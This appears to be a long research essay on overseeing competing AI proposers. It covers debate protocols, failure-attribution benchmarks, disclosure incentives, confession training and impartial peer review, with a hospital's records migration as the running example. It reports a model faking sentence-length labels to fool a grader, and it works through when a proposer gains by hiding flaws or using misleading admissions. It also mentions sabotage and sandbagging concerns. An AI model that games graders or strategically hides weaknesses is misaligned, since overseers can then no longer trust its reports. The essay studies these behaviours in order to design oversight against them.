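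4. A random draw from these probabilities gives every part a provisional answer, and a fixed rule works out what this implies for the question. The prover gains if the first estimate was wrong in the direction it named and loses if the error went the other way.
5. The prover picks the part whose estimate it thinks is most mistaken, and the debate continues with that part as the new question.
6. Once a part is simple enough, a human judge settles it, and the estimate for that part is compared with the judge's answer.

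In each round, the prover's reward is

(1/ρ)ᵏ · s · (v − p),

and the estimator gets the negative of it. Here p is the estimator's earlier probability and v is 1 if the provisional answer, or in the last round the judge's answer, is yes and 0 if it is no. The prover's call, s, is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number of rounds still to come is k, so later rounds count for more. The number ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the answer is to errors about the parts.

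Suppose one of the 200 steps is broken and neither side knows which. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the prover split the question into all 200 steps at once. The estimator predicts that exactly one step fails and gives each a 99.5 per cent chance of working. The prover picks a step and challenges this figure as too low. In 199 cases out of 200, the step works and the prover gains 0.005. In the remaining case, it loses 0.995. On average the prover gains nothing, so the estimator can reject the plan without knowing where the flaw is.

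### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves. If the prover can answer every part correctly and its way of splitting the question is stable enough, an honest prover earns an average of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

against any estimator, where d is the number of times the debate splits a question. In the other half, for any prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computation, that holds the prover's average reward to about this amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. This half needs no stability. If training reaches a point where the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover, and the prover has chosen its strategy with that in mind, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, provided the conditions for the first half almost always hold.

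Stability means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, if each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of all studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

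By this definition, a plan is least stable when every step must work. With 200 steps, a 0.5 per cent doubt about each can add up to certain failure, so ρ is 200. If the same plan failed only once 20 steps had failed, ρ would be 10.

The low stability hurts honest provers. Suppose all 200 steps work, but a dishonest estimator says exactly one fails. Whichever step the prover picks, it gains just 0.005. Its average reward in the last round therefore differs by only half a percentage point between a sound plan and one that fails. Splitting the plan into halves instead of 200 parts does not solve this. After eight rounds of halving, the guaranteed reward is 1/512, and training would need roughly as many debates as there are steps to get a useful signal. In such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the method will reject some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from false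 ones.

An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one part is true given the answers to others. The corrected version uses the overall probability of each part.

To use the theorem for plans, a hospital would need several things to be true:

- The question must have a yes-or-no answer with a checkable argument on either side. "Would every step work in a rehearsal?" may qualify, but "Is this the best plan for our patients?" does not.
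- The prover must know the answer to every part it raises.
- The plan, or at least the argument for it, must have enough slack to survive several mistakes.
- The human judge must answer the small questions correctly.
- Training must produce a good estimator. The proof shows that one exists, but constructs it using the true answers, which nobody has in practice.

The guarantee is also an average over many debates, so it supports using the method to train a proposer but doesn't ensure that the head of IT reaches the right verdict on one particular plan. The estimator also has no plan of its own. If system B took this role and also won the contest whenever plan A was rejected, its loss from a dishonest estimate might be small compared with the prize.

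The requirement for slack could still improve plans. A prover trained this way does better when its argument does not depend on any single claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer who supplies many tests, so that a reviewer can accept the code while doubting each test. System A might similarly rehearse the switch in several departments and add a second way to restore the records.

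### A safety case that depends on solving the problem

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside an AI company would not sabotage the work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. One of their key assumptions is that the debate method avoids obfuscated arguments. They rely on prover-estimator debate for this, which was still unpublished, and acknowledge that it needs stability. If stability fails for a question, they expect the method to return no answer rather than a false one, which would be safe but not very useful if it happened often.

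The sketch also limits the damage a missed flaw could do. It covers research questions that involve no value judgements, in a setting where a few wrong answers cannot cause great harm. One copy of the system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report, and then the developers reset the data centre. A hospital that moves all its records in one weekend has no such protection. Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible yet, because it also requires reliable human judgements and evidence that the system is not holding back during training.

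### How well models find errors in long records

Experiments on finished work give some idea of how hard it is to locate a mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of records from tasks that groups of AI agents failed. The model being tested must name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave recent models records averaging 9 steps and longer ones averaging 29.

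| Model | Right step, shorter records | Right step, longer records | Right agent, longer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

The models were much better at naming the agent than the step. The percentages for the longer records are consistent with a sample of only 28, so one record changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points and the ranking of the models means little.

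A more elaborate method does not clearly do better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace information backwards from the final failure, select up to four suspect steps, and ask a model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. With GPT-4o, an older model, the method found the right step in 50.0 per cent of the shorter records and 32.8 per cent of the longer ones, compared with 19.1 and 4.2 per cent for random guessing. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the models and samples differ.

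A model's internal activity may contain information about errors that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the step containing the error in 48 per cent of the shorter records, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14 per cent. With better methods, a model may therefore be able to locate some flaws that look diffuse. But the classifier might also have learned where in a record the labelled errors tend to fall.

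In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show that position alone can often locate a failure. In their tests, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. They also replayed 596 failures by AI agents in simulated airline and retail customer service, looking for the first action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 11.1 per cent of the failures had one. Mostly the agent had stopped too early, so there was no harmful step to find.

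On another benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), the way a model reads a record greatly affects how accurately it locates errors. TRAIL contains 148 records in which people marked 841 errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read a whole record at once. Of the places where GPT-5.4 reported an error, 29 per cent matched a marked error in research tasks and 7 per cent in longer programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34 and 0 per cent. When GPT-5.4 instead checked each part separately within a system built by the researchers' company, Deepchecks, its scores rose to 82 and 86 per cent. These scores don't count the errors a model misses, so they don't show that the system found most of the marked errors.

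Checking parts separately can also miss flaws. In one example from Madvil and colleagues, an agent had to find two figures in a video and made them up. The separate checks caught the invented figures and a formatting error, but the system detected the poor search for evidence and the repeated failed attempts only when it assessed the run as a whole.

Errors are still hard to trace in long records of programming work. *CodeTracer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on finding the recorded steps that contributed to errors. The models scored between 46 and 48 per cent on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. Harder tasks had longer records and took more computation to search.

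A critic of a plan has a harder job than the models in most of these tests. On Who&When, the model is told that the task failed and is given a record of what happened. System B must judge from the plan alone whether it would fail.

### Criticising the plan as a whole

A critic can give evidence about the plan's overall chance of success instead of searching for a faulty step. Suppose 12 of 20 comparable hospitals failed to complete a similar weekend switch. If each switch had about 200 steps that all had to work, this would mean a failure rate of just under 0.5 per cent per step, which no inspection of the steps would reveal. The head of IT can check the record, but system B will choose hospitals where the switch went badly and system A will choose those where it went well. It is better for the hospital to decide which cases count as comparable before it sees the plans.

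Forecasts of overall success can expose overconfidence before anyone knows the result. If system A gives its plan a 95 per cent chance of working, and the steps are independent, that implies the average step fails only about once in 3,900 attempts. The head of IT can ask what experience supports that figure. This resembles the consistency check in prover-estimator debate, although here the proposer has to defend the probabilities.

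A count of errors is a poor substitute for such a forecast. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) compared AI systems on scientific tasks, using a language model to grade the results. Claude Opus 4.6 made 30 times as many errors as GPT-5.4 but succeeded almost as often, in 83.9 per cent of cases against GPT-5.4's 88.6 per cent. Evidently, many errors did little damage or the system recovered from them. System B could list a dozen real mistakes in plan A without showing that the plan would fail.

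A monitor can recognise likely failures without finding their cause. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's internal activity departed from that in 64 successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, this measure ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for counting the steps. A language model that read the runs called 99 per cent of them failures, and its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones. They recommend using such measures to decide which runs people should review first, since many alarms would be false if failures were rare. The method needs a finished run, so a hospital could apply it to a rehearsal but not to a written plan.

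A rehearsal on a copy of the records tests all the steps together. If plan A has a 63 per cent chance of failing, and the rehearsals reproduce the causes, three rehearsals would reveal at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. Testing one chosen step three times would reveal a failure only 1.5 per cent of the time. A rehearsal can also expose mismatched date formats, unrealistic schedules and an overloaded network. It can't show some things, such as how tired nurses will cope with a new screen on Monday morning.

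The hospital can also carry out the plan in stages and stop when something goes wrong. Suppose it divides the 200 steps into ten stages of 20, each with a 9.5 per cent chance of failing. If the hospital can undo a failed stage and try it once more, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance that the whole plan fails drops from 63 to about 9 per cent. If a permanent mistake caused the failure, the second attempt will fail too, but the technicians have only 20 steps to search. Plan B already works in stages, moving one department at a time. Staging also has risks, because staff must use two systems for months and some problems may appear only once most departments have switched.

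### Why a rival's general doubt carries little weight

System B may honestly believe that plan A will probably fail but be unable to say where. The judge should still discount that doubt like any other unproven claim, and system A can hardly dispel it by argument. If system A shows that one of the plan's 200 steps works, system B can reply that the problem must lie in one of the other 199.

The objection often applies to system B's own plan. If plan B has 300 steps with the same failure rate, it is more likely to fail than plan A, so system B has little reason to raise it. The head of IT should at least ask system B to compare the two plans, for example by giving a probability of success for each and explaining the difference. The head of IT can check an answer such as "plan B can lose any one department's copy and continue."

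Ignoring general doubts can mean dismissing correct ones. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. A system trained on thousands of projects might recognise a plan that will fail in the same way. The head of IT can't tell from system B's criticism whether it has recognised such a plan or is bluffing, but can order a rehearsal, whose result doesn't depend on why system B asked for it.

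## Admitting a weakness before a rival exposes it

System B may be unable to say where plan A will fail, but system A wrote the plan and may know its weak points. Suppose system A has noticed that nobody ever tested the backup. It can admit this in the plan, or keep quiet and hope that system B does not bring it up. If it cares only about winning, it should admit the weakness when

p · L_exposed > L_admitted.

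Here p is the probability that system B exposes the weakness, L_exposed is the damage to system A's chance of winning if B exposes it, and L_admitted is the damage if A admits it first. If admission lowers A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and exposure lowers it by 30, silence lowers it by 30p points on average, so admission is better for A when p is greater than one in three.

To expose the flaw, system B must find it, decide to mention it and convince the head of IT. If the chances of these are 70, 90 and 80 per cent, the chance of exposure, p, is about 50 per cent and system A should admit the weakness. If the maintenance logs are missing and system B has only a 40 per cent chance of convincing the head of IT, p falls to about 25 per cent and system A should keep quiet. The threat of exposure therefore gives a system little reason to admit flaws that a rival would probably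 miss or fail to prove. It gives no reason to admit flaws that all the plans share, because no rival wants to mention them.

A penalty for concealment lowers the threshold. If the hospital raised the loss for an exposed flaw from 30 points to 50, system A would do better to admit the flaw whenever the probability of exposure was above 20 per cent. But the hospital would have to decide whether to penalise a proposer that did not know about the flaw. If it excuses ignorance, system A has a reason not to examine its own plan too closely. If it doesn't, system A has a reason to find and repair flaws before anyone else sees the plan, but may lose points for a flaw it could not have found.

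### What silence tells the judge

In the trial restore example earlier, a head of IT who knew that system A had a result could treat silence as bad news, so system A had reason to report even a tolerable result. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) credits this argument to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

The argument fails if the listener cannot tell whether the speaker has anything to report, a case Dye (1985) analysed. Suppose system A may have run a trial of its copying tool on a sample of old records. The share copied correctly could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with every figure equally likely, and the head of IT values the plan by the share he expects. He thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that system A ran the trial, and system A cannot prove that it didn't.

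In this case, system A does best to report any result above 33 per cent and hide anything lower. Out of 100 such proposers, 25 are silent because they ran no trial, and their tools would copy 50 per cent of the records on average. Another 25 are silent because their results were bad, averaging 17 per cent. The head of IT therefore expects 33 per cent from a silent proposer, so a proposer with a worse result gains by staying silent too. Even if the head of IT were 96 per cent sure that system A had run the trial, it could still gain by hiding any result below 17 per cent.

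The hospital can remove this excuse by requiring the trial or having the test software record every run. It cannot do the same for a flaw that system A noticed while writing the plan, because noticing a flaw leaves no such record.

### How the threat changes the plan

The prospect of exposure can also affect which plan a proposer writes. In the model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, an agent first picks a project with an uncertain result. The agent then obtains proof of the result with probability q_A, and a challenger obtains it with probability q_B. Each may show the proof or withhold it. An observer, who cannot see which project the agent picked or who has proof, forms an estimate b of the result. Finally, everyone learns the true result x. The agent's payoff is

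αx + (1 − α)b,

where α, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent cares about the true result compared with the observer's estimate. The challenger wants the estimate to be low. So the agent shows only results that are better than the observer would assume from silence, and the challenger shows only those that are worse.

Suppose system A can use either of two copying methods, which the head of IT cannot tell apart. The careful method is certain to be worth 4. The bold one is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, so it averages 3. The head of IT expects the careful method, and system A cares only about his estimate. Suppose also that system A has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining proof and system B has none. If the bold method succeeds, system A can prove it half the time, so the estimate averages 5. If it fails, system A says nothing and the estimate stays at 4. The bold method therefore earns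 an average estimate of 4.5, compared with 4 for the careful one, so system A switches to it even though it is worth less on average.

System A does not benefit from hiding its weaknesses. A head of IT who understands the temptation to hide them stops assuming that silence means 4, and system A gets an average estimate of 3. It would have done better if it had been unable to hide anything.

The table shows the average estimate system A would get from switching to the bold method, with each party's chance of proof set at either 50 per cent or zero. In the last column, a method worth only 2 replaces the careful one, so the bold method is the better choice.

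| Who may obtain proof | Careful method worth 4 | Careful method worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only system A | 4.5, so it switches to the worse method | 3, so it switches to the better method |
| Only system B | 3, so it keeps the better method | 1.5, so it keeps the worse method |
| Both | 3.5, so it keeps the better method | 2.5, so it switches to the better method |

System A takes too much risk when only it may have proof, and can be too cautious when only system B may have it, because system B would reveal a failure and hide a success. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that if both are equally likely to have proof, these two effects cancel out and system A picks the project with the best average result. The only exception is when neither system can ever obtain proof and system A doesn't care about the true result.

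They also work out how bad the imbalance can get. An agent with better access than the challenger always receives at least half of what the best project would have earned. If the challenger has better access, the guaranteed share is only

(α + (1 − α)q_A) / (α + (1 − α)q_B).

With α at 0.2, q_B at 50 per cent and q_A at 10 per cent, this is 47 per cent. It rises to 87 per cent if q_A is 40 per cent. So a hospital that gives system B full access to system A's test environment should make sure that system A can also prove its successes. In practice, a proposer will usually know more about its own plan than a rival does, so excessive gambling is the more likely problem, and the hospital has a reason to share system A's test results with system B.

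The observer in the model cannot see the project, but the head of IT can read the plans, so the results apply to choices he would not recognise as risky from the text. They also require some proof before the decision, for example from a trial on a few records.

In another version, without a challenger, the agent favours projects that are more likely to yield proof. Suppose one method is certain to be worth 4 but impossible to demonstrate before the deadline, while another is worth 2 or 0 with equal probability and always easy to demonstrate. If the head of IT expects the second method, he will take silence as a sign that it failed. A system that optimises mainly for his estimate may then stay with the second method, which is worth only 1 on average. Demanding checkable evidence can therefore lead proposers to write plans that are easy to demonstrate instead of better ones.

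### Admissions in mock trials

The inequality favours admission only if admitting a weakness does less damage than having a rival expose it. Psychologists have tested this with mock juries, and call admitting the weakness first "stealing thunder".

*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reports two experiments. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence lawyer raised it before the prosecutor repeated it. The fact was two earlier convictions for the same crime, according to *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation* (Struthers and McMinn, 2012). In the second experiment, 148 students heard a civil case about asbestos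 exposure, where the damaging fact was a history of smoking. Either no one mentioned it, the opposing lawyer revealed it, or the witness himself did.

In both experiments, early admission significantly reduced the damage. Williams and colleagues' analysis suggested that it worked by making the side that admitted the fact seem more credible.

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that mock jurors reinterpreted a damaging fact as less serious when the defendant's own lawyer disclosed it, even if the lawyer did not play it down. This happened whether or not the opposing lawyer also mentioned the fact. But the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the defendant's lawyer had used it on them.

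The evidence is less consistent than these two papers suggest. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, reports that in courtroom and political studies, people are usually most persuasive when nobody mentions the damaging fact, less so when they admit it, and least when someone else reveals it. But the effect was smallest in legal settings, and the 1993 and 2003 papers disagree about whether credibility explains it. Kotowski's own experiment varied whether readers knew about the tactic, and its results did not support his hypotheses. Struthers and McMinn also list studies of dating in which early admission made no significant difference.

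The effect is a problem for a judge who wants to choose well, because two earlier convictions are equally relevant whichever lawyer mentions them, and an untested backup is equally dangerous whoever points it out. An admission against a proposer's own interest deserves some trust, but a proposer under threat of exposure may admit a weakness simply because that is the least damaging option. The head of IT can believe system A's admission that the backup is untested without concluding that the system is honest about everything else.

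Admitting a weakness early may be especially likely to sway overloaded judges. Struthers and McMinn describe an experiment by Howard, Brewer and Williams in which some mock jurors heard a recording of a trial at low volume and high speed, with more complicated words. Early admission made guilty verdicts less likely among these jurors, but not among those who could follow the arguments. A head of IT skimming a 200-step plan is in a similar position to the overloaded jurors.

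Warning the judge about the tactic may also deter honest admissions. If system B can make an admission as damaging as exposure by calling it a trick, system A loses 30 points whether it admits the flaw or is exposed, so it has no reason to admit anything unless exposure is certain. Even if the accusation only raises the damage of admission from 10 points to 20, the chance of exposure above which admission is worthwhile rises from one in three to two in three. The head of IT would do better to judge how serious the flaw is and ignore speculation about why system A admitted it.

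### Admissions that mislead

A proposer can also use admissions to distract the judge. Kotowski retells the psychologist Robert Cialdini's story of a waiter who warned customers that a dish they had ordered was not very good and suggested a slightly cheaper one. They concluded that he was on their side, ordered more on his advice and left larger tips. System A could similarly admit that its staff guide is badly laid out. If it loses 1 point for the guide but gains 3 because the rest of the plan becomes more believable, the admission benefits system A even if nobody would ever have mentioned the guide. The admission is true, but it misleads the head of IT if he takes it as a sign that system A has nothing worse to hide.

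Seeming candid may not require disclosing much. In one main and five supplementary experiments, Guyer, Lawrence and Fabrigar found that messages explaining why someone had decided to confess improved the confessor's reputation, even though they revealed nothing more about what the person had done. System A could therefore earn the head of IT's trust with a paragraph about its commitment to openness, when that trust should depend on the details it discloses.

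System A can also hide a serious flaw in a long list. If it admits 40 weaknesses and the head of IT has time to look into only five, chosen at random, there is a 12.5 per cent chance that he will look into the backup. If system B later complains about the backup, system A can point out that it disclosed the problem on page 30.

Bland wording can make a later accusation sound like old news. System A might write that "restoration will follow the supplier's standard procedure, which has not yet been exercised on site". This is accurate, but a busy reader may not realise that the hospital could be left with no working records system. When system B says so, it seems to repeat a point that everyone has already considered. Struthers and McMinn describe a study by Ondrus which suggests that this can work. Journalists read about a politician who had failed to pay $300,000 in child support, and they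 found the story less interesting when he had revealed it himself than when a reporter had uncovered it. In a related study, however, people who had to write such a story wrote more when the politician had admitted the facts.

The hospital can make these tactics harder by asking each proposer for its three most serious weaknesses, in order of the harm they could do. Each entry should state what would happen if things went wrong and how the head of IT could check this. System B could then object that an entry understates the harm or that the list omits a worse flaw. The head of IT would have a more specific claim to examine than a general accusation of insincerity.

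### Rewarding honesty separately

A different approach is to stop admissions from reducing the proposer's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model can admit that it broke a rule without reducing that reward.

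In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them, apparently to fool the grader. In its confession, it admitted that the letter did not meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of answers. That is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in 20 per cent of answers, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of the violations. OpenAI reports that most of the unconfessed violations involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not noticed, rather than attempts to mislead.

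The researchers also trained a model using a weak, easily fooled grader to score both its answers and its confessions. This grader's scores for the answers rose during training, while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting worse. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed in nearly 100 per cent of cases where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is generally easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince a grader. That may not hold for a model that can predict which false statements the grader will accept. If a model claims it has nothing to confess, checking that claim can be as hard as checking the original answer.

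OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives a more detailed analysis of the effect of training and a preliminary comparison with monitoring a model's written reasoning. It likens confession to an "anonymous tip line" for turning oneself in (quoted in Willison, 2026). Unlike a real informant, the model collects a reward for confessing and keeps whatever it earned by misbehaving.

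A proposer trained in this way is rewarded for admitting a flaw and not penalized for it, so it has a reason to admit the flaw even when no rival could expose it. System A would have a reason to confess that it called the backup reliable without any evidence, even if plan B had the same flaw or system B could never have found it. The threat of exposure by a rival would not give system A a reason to confess in either case.

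Confession cannot reveal a flaw that system A has not noticed, but system B might find it. Confession also gives system A no reason to improve the plan, because it can admit the flaw, leave it in place and still keep its reward. The threat of exposure does encourage repairs. In OpenAI's tests, models reported whether they had followed their instructions, which is easier for them to assess than whether a plan will work.

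This separation is hard to maintain in a contest. If the head of IT reads system A's confession before choosing a plan, system A again loses 10 points for admitting the problem with the backup. During training, a developer could avoid this by having one judge choose plans without seeing the confessions and a separate model score the confessions. After training, the hospital could read both the plans and the confessions. But if the developer later trained the system on the hospital's actual choices, the system would lose reward for candid confessions and could learn to leave out whatever had lost it the contract.

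Rival criticism could also help to score the confessions. If system B proves that the backup is untested and system A's confession omitted this, the scorer can tell that the confession was incomplete, but not whether system A knew about the problem.

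## Letting proposers assess rivals without gaining from the verdict

A developer can score confessions separately so that a proposer doesn't lose its reward by admitting a flaw, and a hospital can treat criticism of rivals similarly. System B has just worked out its own way of moving the same records, so it may be able to identify plan A's weak points better than any outsider. Kovařík wanted fully adversarial rewards to make such a rival report flaws. The opposite approach is to use system B's reports but prevent them from affecting plan B's chance of winning.

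Selection rules with this property are called impartial. Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz, in *Sum of Us* (2009), and Holzman and Moulin introduced the idea for groups whose members choose a winner from among themselves. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) defines a rule as impartial if a participant's probability of selection does not depend on the scores it gives to others. For system B, this means

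P(B wins | r, s) = P(B wins | r′, s),

where r and r′ are any two reports that system B might submit, and s stands for everyone else's reports.

If there are only two proposers and the judge must pick one, an impartial rule cannot use their reports, because whatever lowers plan A's chance raises plan B's. If the hospital can also keep its old records system, a coin toss could pick one plan for consideration. The rival would review it, and the head of IT would accept or reject it. If the coin picks plan A, plan B's proposer has already lost, so it gains nothing by lying. But the head of IT never considers plan B, which may have been the better plan.

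### Dividing the proposers into two groups

With more proposers, the hospital can use a partition mechanism. Suppose six systems, A to F, each submit a plan:

1. The hospital tosses a coin for each system to make it a reviewer or a candidate. Say A, C and E become reviewers, and B, D and F become candidates.
2. The reviewers' own plans drop out of the contest.
3. Each reviewer reads the candidates' plans and nominates those it considers sound.
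4. The candidate with the most nominations from reviewers wins. The hospital ignores anything the candidates say about each other.

System A cannot win no matter what it writes, and system B has no say in the result, so neither gains by disparaging a rival. System A also has no reason to hide a flaw in plan B that its own plan shares, provided the hospital never uses the report against system A later.

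The drawback is that the most popular plan has only a 1/2 chance of being a candidate. Even when it is one, each of its supporters has a 1/2 chance of being a candidate too, and candidates' opinions don't count. So if the plan would get d nominations if everyone could vote, the winner has the support of at least d/4 participants on average, but perhaps no more.

*Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) describes a rule that raises this guarantee to d/2. It uses more than two groups and counts nominations from more of them as fewer candidates remain. No impartial rule can guarantee more than d/2, as a case with two proposers shows. If systems A and B nominate each other, one of them, say A, has at most a 50 per cent chance of winning. If system A then withdraws its nomination of plan B, plan A is the only plan with a nomination. But system A's report cannot affect its own chance of winning, so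 it still wins at most half the time.

Rules that don't use randomness do even worse. According to *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (2022), Holzman and Moulin showed that when each participant nominates exactly one other, any such impartial rule will, for some set of votes, either pick someone nobody nominated or pass over someone everyone else nominated.

The hospital could instead let each group choose a finalist from the other, and have the head of IT compare the two. This wastes fewer plans but is no longer impartial, because a system that expects to reach the final would gain by choosing a weak opponent. If the hospital has two contracts to award, it can avoid this by giving one to each finalist. But *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) warns that the results can still be poor if all the best participants end up in the same group. If coin tosses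 decide the groups, the two best plans land in the same group half the time, and one of them loses a contract to a worse plan.

The loss can be smaller when there are many winners. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025), which lists AI alignment among the possible applications, gives the selection rule a prediction of which participants will receive the most nominations. When the number of winners is large, the winners' combined nominations are close to the highest possible total if the prediction is accurate, and at least about 63 per cent of that total if it is not. This would suit a developer drawing up a long shortlist better than a hospital that needs one plan.

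All these guarantees concern nominations. Whether a popular plan would work depends on how carefully the reviewers read it.

### No reason to lie and no reason to look

Exposing a flaw was worth q · g − r · l − c to a proposer in an ordinary contest. Under an impartial rule, criticism cannot change the critic's chance of winning, so g and l are both zero and exposing a flaw is worth −c, where c is the effort involved. A proposer rewarded only for winning therefore does best to call a rival's plan sound without reading it.

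The theory fills this gap by assuming that participants who can't influence their own chances will nominate whoever they think deserves the prize, which *Optimal Impartial Selection* considers often reasonable. The assumption is plausible for people who care about their profession. But if an AI system's training rewards only winning, nothing in the contest makes its reviews more careful or honest, and it may still disparage rivals out of habits learned in ordinary contests.

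### Astronomers who rank each other's applications

The astronomer Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 telescope-time applications for the European Southern Observatory (ESO) when he began looking for a better system. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed that applicants review each other's applications, an arrangement now called distributed peer review. Each applicant would rank a handful of rival applications or have their own rejected. The organisers would then merge these lists into one overall ranking.

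To encourage careful work, Merrifield and Saari would tie reviewing to the reviewer's own chances, which is the opposite of impartiality. Applicants would rank the applications in the order they expected the community to choose, rather than by their own preferences. Each would receive a score of

Q = 1 − D / (m²/2),

where m is the number of applications on the list, with m²/2 rounded down if necessary. D is found by adding up how many places each application's position differs from its position in the overall ranking of the same m applications. A perfect match scores 1 and a reversed list scores 0. Applicants with high scores would move a few places up the overall ranking, and those with low scores would move down.

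In a simulation with 100 applicants, 85 per cent ranked competently, 10 per cent at random and 5 per cent in deliberately reversed order. The scores distinguished these groups fairly well. Merrifield and Saari suggested, as an example, rewarding scores above 0.6 and penalising those below 0.3.

This rewards a reviewer for predicting what the others will think, even if they have all missed something. Suppose system B ranks four plans and is the only reviewer to notice that the favourite relies on an untested backup. If it moves that plan from first place to last and keeps the others in order, D is 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 and its score is 0.25, low enough for a penalty. With eight plans, the same honest ranking would score 0.56 and earn neither a reward nor a penalty. In both cases, system B would do better to rank the flawed plan first.

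Merrifield and Saari acknowledge that their procedure gives reviewers no way to present "killer arguments", such as pointing out that someone did the same science in 1982. They also worry about "conservative mediocrity", since reviewers may not dare to support a long shot. They suggest that experts could check the approved applications for fatal problems at the end. That might catch the untested backup, but the reviewer who had noticed it would still lose out. The Gemini Observatory tried distributed review in 2014 with a form that included a "fatal flaw" checkbox (*The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program*, 2014). A hospital could use one too, and ask for evidence whenever a reviewer ticks it.

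### Results from telescopes and research funders

The largest test of distributed review comes from ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. Since 2021, most applicants there have had to name a team member to rank ten other proposals, or have their own proposal rejected. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares the results with those of the expert panels ALMA used before, drawing on more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews.

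Distributed review largely reproduced the panels' broad patterns, such as which regions' proposals did well. But two individual reviewers ranked the same pair of proposals in the same order only 56 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random ranking. Panel members agreed about as often before they met, and 63 to 71 per cent of the time after discussion.

None of the study's four main questions was about reviewers marking down rivals. The similar level of agreement is weak evidence against widespread sabotage, since reviewers who pushed strong proposals to the bottom would have agreed less often. But ALMA also began hiding applicants' names when it introduced distributed review, which makes the two periods hard to compare. Reviewers also had little to gain from sabotage, because each ranked only ten of about 1,600 proposals. They had to use every rank from 1 to 10, so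 they could not mark everyone down.

Lack of effort is easier to see in the results. In 2025, reviewers who saw only the written comments rated 54 per cent of a sample of reviews as high quality, 36 per cent as adequate and 10 per cent as low quality. At that rate, a team that receives ten reviews has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one of low quality. Carpenter and Corvillón say that reviewers have an incentive to do less when there is no panel discussion, for example by summarising a proposal instead of criticising it. Mandatory reviewing may add to the problem, because it includes people who would rather have declined.

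ALMA had earlier asked applicants to rate the comments they received. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) reports that they rated 73 per cent of comments as helpful in the first year. But applicants tended to prefer comments that came with a good rank for their own proposal. A hospital that let system A grade system B's criticism would therefore probably reward flattery. ESO also uses distributed review for smaller programmes, and in its surveys applicants rated only about 12 per cent of reviews as unhelpful.

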